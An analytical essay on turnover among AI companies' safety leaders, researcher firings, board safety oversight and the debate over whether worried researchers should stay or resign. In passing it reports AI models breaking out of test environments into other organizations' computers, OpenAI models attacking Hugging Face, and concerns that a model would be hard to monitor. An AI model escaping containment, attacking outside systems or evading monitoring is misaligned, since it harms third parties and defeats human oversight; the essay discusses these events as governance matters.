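There is a good argument for a merger like OpenAI's, even though it looks like a demotion for safety. As The Next Web points out, a central safety team may write warnings that nobody acts on, because its staff work far from the people who build the models. A specialist in biological weapons who sits with the training team can hear of a strange result the same afternoon. She also avoids the late consultations that frustrated the ethics workers Ali and colleagues studied. And she can more easily write the code for a safety method herself, as Neel Nanda advises, because she already works with the code it has to fit into.

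The drawback is that the specialist's manager, who influences her pay and promotion, also wants the training run to finish on time. MF Global weakened its risk officer by moving him under the chief operating officer. Jain's position under Glaese is somewhat different, because Glaese is responsible for both safety and research and can't treat a safety problem as someone else's. But when the two goals conflict, Glaese can decide between them herself, so disagreements that used to reach Chen or Altman may no longer reach them.

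Dividing the work by subject also means that someone has to consider the groups' results together. Suppose the cybersecurity group finds that a model can break out of its test environment, and the self-improvement group finds that it can train a better copy of itself. Each result alone might call for more monitoring, but the two together might call for a halt. OpenAI says that Jain sees both groups' results and that the Safety Advisory Group reviews each model across all the risks. This could work well, provided the subject leaders pass on ambiguous results as well as clear ones.

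### Two disputes in October 2026

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and called for the kind of rigor found at nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI has a culture of learning by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures that get bigger as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

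It is too early to judge Robinson's replacement. A successor can write the next report, and readers may notice no difference, because the report describes a release that other people decide on. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for only three and a half years but counted himself among its longest-serving employees, so there may have been few long relationships left for his departure to break, as in Shaw's high-turnover restaurants.

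OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers was reported on 1 October, and press reports give no sign that it was connected to Robinson's resignation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

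OpenAI accused all three of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny telling the press about worries that Astra would be hard to monitor. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI rejected their version and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

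Outsiders can't tell which side is right, but events have partly tested one of the three's predictions. In an open letter on 8 October, they feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire were starting to assess the company's models and monitoring from inside. So OpenAI did not drop METR, although the letter may have made that harder. METR will still have to build a working relationship with a new contact, who may be more careful about what to share after seeing what happened to Korbak. The letter's other warning, that colleagues had become afraid to speak, is much harder to check.

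### Seats on the board's safety committee

OpenAI's formal oversight grew stronger while its safety leaders were leaving. The company created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. By September, he had left the committee and Zico Kolter had become its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the committee could require precautions, up to stopping a release.

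Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that at other times its requests for more data had delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back. This sworn testimony is the best evidence that a written power can slow a release at OpenAI regardless of who leads the safety teams.

Kolter's account, as Not For Private Gain reports it, doesn't show how effective the committee's power would be against strong resistance. It leaves out when and why the delays happened, so they can't be matched with any departure. The company's leaders may have accepted them because they respected the committee, or because the delays were short. The members are also part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff, so they must rely largely on evidence from the company's safety teams.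 A new head of safety who hears less from colleagues will have less to pass on to them. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the agents' messages in May or the server crash in July.

Later in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee, and be a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Christiano already had a great deal of standing. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and then founded his own research organization.

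In the other OpenAI cases, a person with standing gave up or lost a formal role. Christiano got one because of his standing, which he doesn't owe to anyone in OpenAI's management. There was also a vacancy to fill, because the restructuring agreements required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board to be in place by late October 2026. His appointment seems to meet that requirement.

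Christiano still has much to learn about the company. If someone with three and a half years there is one of its longest-serving employees, almost everyone he worked with before 2021 has left. He will also have to rely on what staff show the committee. He is keeping his post at the US government's center for AI testing, but because of his appointment he will stay out of all model evaluations there.

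### Handovers at Anthropic and Google

In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. McCandlish had overseen the first year of the Responsible Scaling Policy and returned to his duties as chief technology officer. Kaplan was also a co-founder, so he already had access to the chief executive, and he could ask McCandlish about anything the documents left unclear.

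Seven months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier model, because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed its security standard for such models, so that it no longer had to guard against some of its own insiders. Either change could have happened under McCandlish. The handover does suggest that a company can refill a post smoothly if it has a second person of similar standing and the previous holder stays at the company. Both conditions will be harder to meet once the co-founders move on.

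Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, both left in open conflict with the company. Their team studied harms such as bias. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 after she searched her correspondence for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. The company accused her of moving confidential documents outside its systems. As in OpenAI's dismissals five years later, the employer cited the handling of information, and the researchers' supporters suspected retaliation.

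Google put Marian Croak, a vice president with more formal authority than Gebru or Mitchell had held, in charge of its research on responsible AI. She announced plans to double the number of researchers to 200. But Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru and Mitchell's manager, resigned in April 2021, and more of the team left over the following year. Croak's higher rank and bigger budget didn't restore the trust of colleagues who thought Google had mistreated Gebru and Mitchell.

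Google's products, however, don't show an obvious loss of caution. Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from general use until March 2023, when it released the chatbot Bard. It probably held the model back to protect its reputation, and released Bard only after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a success. The Ethical AI team may have had little influence on these decisions before or after the dismissals.

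### Comparing the cases

| Who left or moved | Standing at the time | Who took over | What followed within about a year | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Sutskever's was very high until November 2023 | Pachocki and Schulman, but OpenAI closed the team | More resignations; Schulman left within three months | The leaders had already lost influence |
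| Madry, OpenAI, July 2024 | High, according to a former colleague | Candela | OpenAI dropped a testing promise | Pressure to release models faster |
| Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Long service and access to the board | Apparently nobody | System cards continued, with lapses | Leaders may never have shared his priorities |
| Candela, OpenAI, early 2025 | Unclear | Nobody for about ten months, then Scandinaro | First safeguards for High capability in biology | A more capable model and a written threshold |
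| Heidecke and Scandinaro, OpenAI, July 2026 | Five years' service and five months' service | Jain under Glaese, with leaders for each risk | The August slowdown, then a restart | The Hugging Face attack and a written threshold |
| McCandlish, Anthropic, October 2024 | Co-founder, and he stayed | Kaplan, also a co-founder | Stricter protections, but a narrower security standard | A more capable model |
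| Gebru and Mitchell, Google, 2020–2021 | High among researchers, poor with managers | Croak, with a higher rank | More resignations; plans for a bigger staff; LaMDA held back | Concern for Google's reputation |

Only the changes from Madry to Candela and from McCandlish to Kaplan seem to have put a new person in roughly the same post. In the other cases, the post itself changed or disappeared. So at OpenAI, a safety leader's written powers have often ended when the leader left.

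The timing of events at OpenAI is weak evidence because so many people left. Besides the leaders in the table and Schulman, Lilian Weng left in November 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage. OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Ten changes in a little over two years is about one every three months, so almost any decision will follow one of them fairly closely. A critic can cite the launch of GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and a defender can cite the August slowdown.

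Written thresholds seem to have kept producing some caution after safety leaders left. OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT agent, its slowdown in August 2026 and Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 all came when a model had reached, or might have reached, a level the company had described beforehand. The cases offer much less evidence on decisions the frameworks leave open, such as how hard to look for a hidden ability or whether to keep a promise when the policy comes up for revision. A trusted person would matter most in those decisions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic loosened a rule within a year of a handover. The previous holders of the roles might have resisted the changes, or they might have drafted them themselves, as Karnofsky later did at Anthropic.

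No AI company publishes what its safety leaders asked for and how often it refused. Without those records from before and after each change of leader, outsiders can't tell whether a successor regained the predecessor's influence. Even full records might not settle the question for Preparedness, because none of its heads stayed long enough to build up much influence for a successor to regain.

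## Does a worried researcher have more influence inside the company or after leaving?

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of this choice. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone they might lose. But a researcher can carry out a threat to leave only once, and if leaving is very easy, people may leave without complaining first.

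Hirschman thought exit could also deprive an organization of its best critics. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education may be the first to pay for a private one, and they are also the ones who would have fought hardest to improve the public school. The most demanding parents leave first if a better but more expensive school is available, but stay longest if the other schools are cheaper and worse.

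For worried staff at OpenAI, Anthropic long looked like a more careful company to move to. Its founders had left OpenAI to start it, and Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved there in 2024. Anthropic's own staff had no similar option, because no equally advanced company seemed more careful. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that departing researchers had mostly criticized OpenAI, and this difference in options may be one reason why.

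Leaving doesn't always get people away from the problem. A parent who moves a child to another school still lives among people the old school educated badly, and a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in the same danger after resigning. Hirschman concluded that the real choice in such cases is between voice from within and voice from outside. He also described how members can become trapped, because the more harm their organization threatens to do, the more strongly they feel that they must stay to prevent the worst.

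His example was the US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

### The case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, put this case to frontier developers' staff in an October open letter for the news site Transformer. He conceded that they have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He thinks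 no company or country is ready to build it safely.

Bengio also warned readers about their own reasoning. He had played down the dangers for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and he suspects others are doing the same.

Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate AI sufficiently in time, so his case doesn't depend on resignations persuading politicians. He wants safety-minded researchers to work on something else, such as the AI that his nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to make safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to that work. He was openly recruiting, so he has a stake in whether his readers leave their jobs, though their employers have a much larger one.

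Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, the AI testing organization. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. He thinks politicians are unlikely to restrain the companies while outsiders can't see what happens inside them. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He left to help make independent checks possible, but he didn't urge his former colleagues to follow him.

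Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had worked on defenses against bioterrorism. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. The letter did not tell readers which decision Anthropic should have made differently.

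Jacob Coxon's resignation, announced on 8 September 2026, drew far more attention. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted themselves more than their competitors.

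Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, giving up shares he would have received two months later. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. His resignation was a judgment about where the company was heading, so it would be hard to prove him wrong by pointing to Anthropic's record.

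### The case for staying

Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic endorsed much of Coxon's warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says the estimate is sincere. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior staff tend to be more worried than junior ones. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

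Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but that he believes the company "is trying its best". Antonin (2026) quotes the post in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, a blog essay that sides with Coxon. Hubinger's post suggests an argument for staying, though it doesn't fully make one. If the problem is unsolved and the company wants to solve it, the people most likely to find a solution have good reason to stay where they can test it on the newest models.

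Three weeks after Bengio's letter, the blogger Scott Alexander worked this argument out in detail in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). He objects to the view that worried companies, countries and employees should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Like Bengio, he would prefer the whole world to slow down, but he wants a backup plan. If the companies that take the danger seriously are six months ahead of those that don't, they could agree to stop improving their models for those six months and study how to make them safe, using systems more advanced than any available today. That plan requires careful companies in the lead and strong safety teams inside them. If the best safety researchers have already resigned, the companies will make poorer use of the six months.

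Alexander defines his opponents as having no plan for what to do if the race continues. That doesn't describe Bengio well, since LawZero is meant to be such a plan. The description fits Coxon better. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon's warning didn't say what anyone should do about the danger.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that a careful company can also improve its competitors. In his November essay, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In Hirschman's terms, they are responding to the threat of losing people. This pressure works only while safety-minded researchers are willing to join some frontier developer. If they all refused, no company could attract them by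 being slightly more careful than the rest. Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, and he admits that the approach works best for a leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

Some work is also hard to do outside the company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its main model. An outsider can criticize that character but can't rewrite it. Carlsmith was speaking only for himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), but he mentions that he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Employees can evidently speak in public, but many will think about how their employer might react.

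### Where the two sides differ

Bengio and Alexander could both be right about how much insiders achieve, because they are talking about different times. Bengio sees that safety staff haven't slowed the race so far, while Alexander is counting on what they could do in a few critical months. The weakness in his plan is that a release would be worth the most then, and in Gibbons and Henderson's model, that kind of temptation ends informal understandings. Alexander acknowledges the risk that the careful companies won't stop when the time comes.

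Researchers who stay don't always speak up, either. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. They may do excellent research, but they have given up on changing the company's decisions.

A second disagreement is about who replaces a researcher who leaves. Benton writes that many safety researchers fear being replaced by "less conscientious people". Suppose a researcher would catch 20% of the serious flaws in a company's models and the replacement would catch 15%. If the researcher leaves, the share of flaws caught falls by 5 percentage points, or by all 20 if the company doesn't fill the job, as OpenAI apparently didn't after Miles Brundage left. But if a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, an equally good replacement lets the company build models as fast as before, and a worse one slows it down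 slightly. Neither outcome makes the models less safe, unless Coxon would have used his position to argue for caution.

Leaving also has a different effect if many people do it together. A company can replace one safety researcher in a few months, but perhaps not fifty. Losing that many could leave it with weaker safeguards and almost as many people building new models. Bengio's appeal would therefore do the most good if capabilities researchers answered it too.

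Safety staff may also lend their employer credibility. Antonin writes that Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety, which means the reputation helped the company recruit someone to build more powerful models. Critics may also go easier on Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, describes a demonstration at the company's stock market debut on 19 November, calling for a ban on AI that can build more capable AI. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then hurried back to the microphone to explain that this didn't mean the company. Tadepalli thought the protesters were too friendly. In another writer's report, one protester said they liked the people who worked at Anthropic.

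This protection has limits. The day before the debut, Nobel laureates and other prominent figures published a statement condemning Anthropic's risk-taking, and it now has more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the group that led the effort. The company still raised more than $81 billion, though nobody can tell how much less it would have raised without respected safety staff.

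Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general objection to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He judges a strategy by what would happen if everyone adopted it. He argues that if two rival companies each consider themselves the responsible one, both will speed up to stay ahead, which from outside looks just like an ordinary race. Alexander replied that he wants companies to try for a pause first and is asking what they should do if that fails (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

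The last point is whether public warnings move governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that quitting and raising the alarm "obviously works". He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may fail and that people should prepare for that. But he expects reasonable calls to quit to help even then, though he isn't sure. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believes such calls could make a global pause less likely. Coxon's resignation is some evidence on this, since his warning reached about as many people as a warning could.

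### What followed Coxon's post

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Leike and Sharma had led safety teams, but Coxon had never held a senior safety role, so his influence with the public didn't come from rank.

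The endorsements from Hubinger and Marks probably stopped readers from dismissing Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. If so, his exit was effective partly because other people had stayed. But the endorsements also puzzled some observers. Buterin thinks it is natural to ask why people are still building something they believe might destroy the world.

Timing mattered too. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organizations' computers. The public had also turned against data centers. In one poll Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise their electricity bills. He adds that repetition can make people believe a claim whether or not it's true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

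Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. On 13 September, House Democratic leader Jeffries said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the speaker to postpone a recess until Congress had passed safeguards. But action in Congress stalled (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

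Company leaders also called for a slowdown within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators among its staff. He wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Neither was a resignation, though Coxon's post may have affected when he published the essay or how strongly he worded it. His three-stage plan, which included coordination with China, was probably already in preparation.

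Some of the slowdown had begun earlier. The employees' petition on pacing dated from July, and OpenAI's pause in training from August. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published the day after Coxon's post, quotes an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki still has his job and has far more say over the pace than Coxon had.

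The clearest changes at Anthropic became public on 30 November. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. With four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, though researchers could keep working with older models during them.

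These decisions involve a real sacrifice, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They also address Coxon's complaint about racing more directly than anything Congress has done. But Amodei described the delay as a precaution and didn't attribute it to pressure from anyone. He still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". Coxon or colleagues who stayed may have contributed to the delay, or it may have had nothing to do with either.

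Governments also acted. The White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and published an accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The UN Security Council heard from Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the summer's incidents. A resignation doesn't explain the hotline or the Council session very well, because a hotline takes time to negotiate and the Council was responding to what the models had done.

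Democrats won control of both houses of the US Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that more than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, we can't tell fear of extinction from anger about electricity bills in the answers. Members of both parties also formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). But on 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear what form Congress's efforts would take, and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI committee because they wanted to keep the subject for themselves.

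By early December, Coxon had almost certainly increased public attention, and he may have sped up some company decisions that were already likely. A law could still follow, since three months is a short time for Congress to pass one.

Other researchers who resign are unlikely to get the same response. The posts by Leike, Sharma and Coxon averaged about 52 million views, but the median was 6.1 million, and these are among the best-known resignations in the industry. Most people who quit get no coverage. A second resignation like Coxon's would also be less surprising.

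What a researcher gives up by leaving varies just as much. Coxon was new to Anthropic and didn't work on safety, so he probably had little influence there to lose, and he could reach far more people by leaving. Hubinger leads safety research there and has already told the public how dangerous he thinks AI is without resigning. If he left, he might get even more attention than Coxon did, but Anthropic would lose one of the people best placed to object from inside. The next person to resign would also have one fewer senior colleague there to confirm their warning.

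Benton's route may avoid part of this trade-off. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic can see much of what an employee sees without depending on the company for promotion, and can report to people outside it. But the company can limit what they see, and they have no vote on whether it releases a model.
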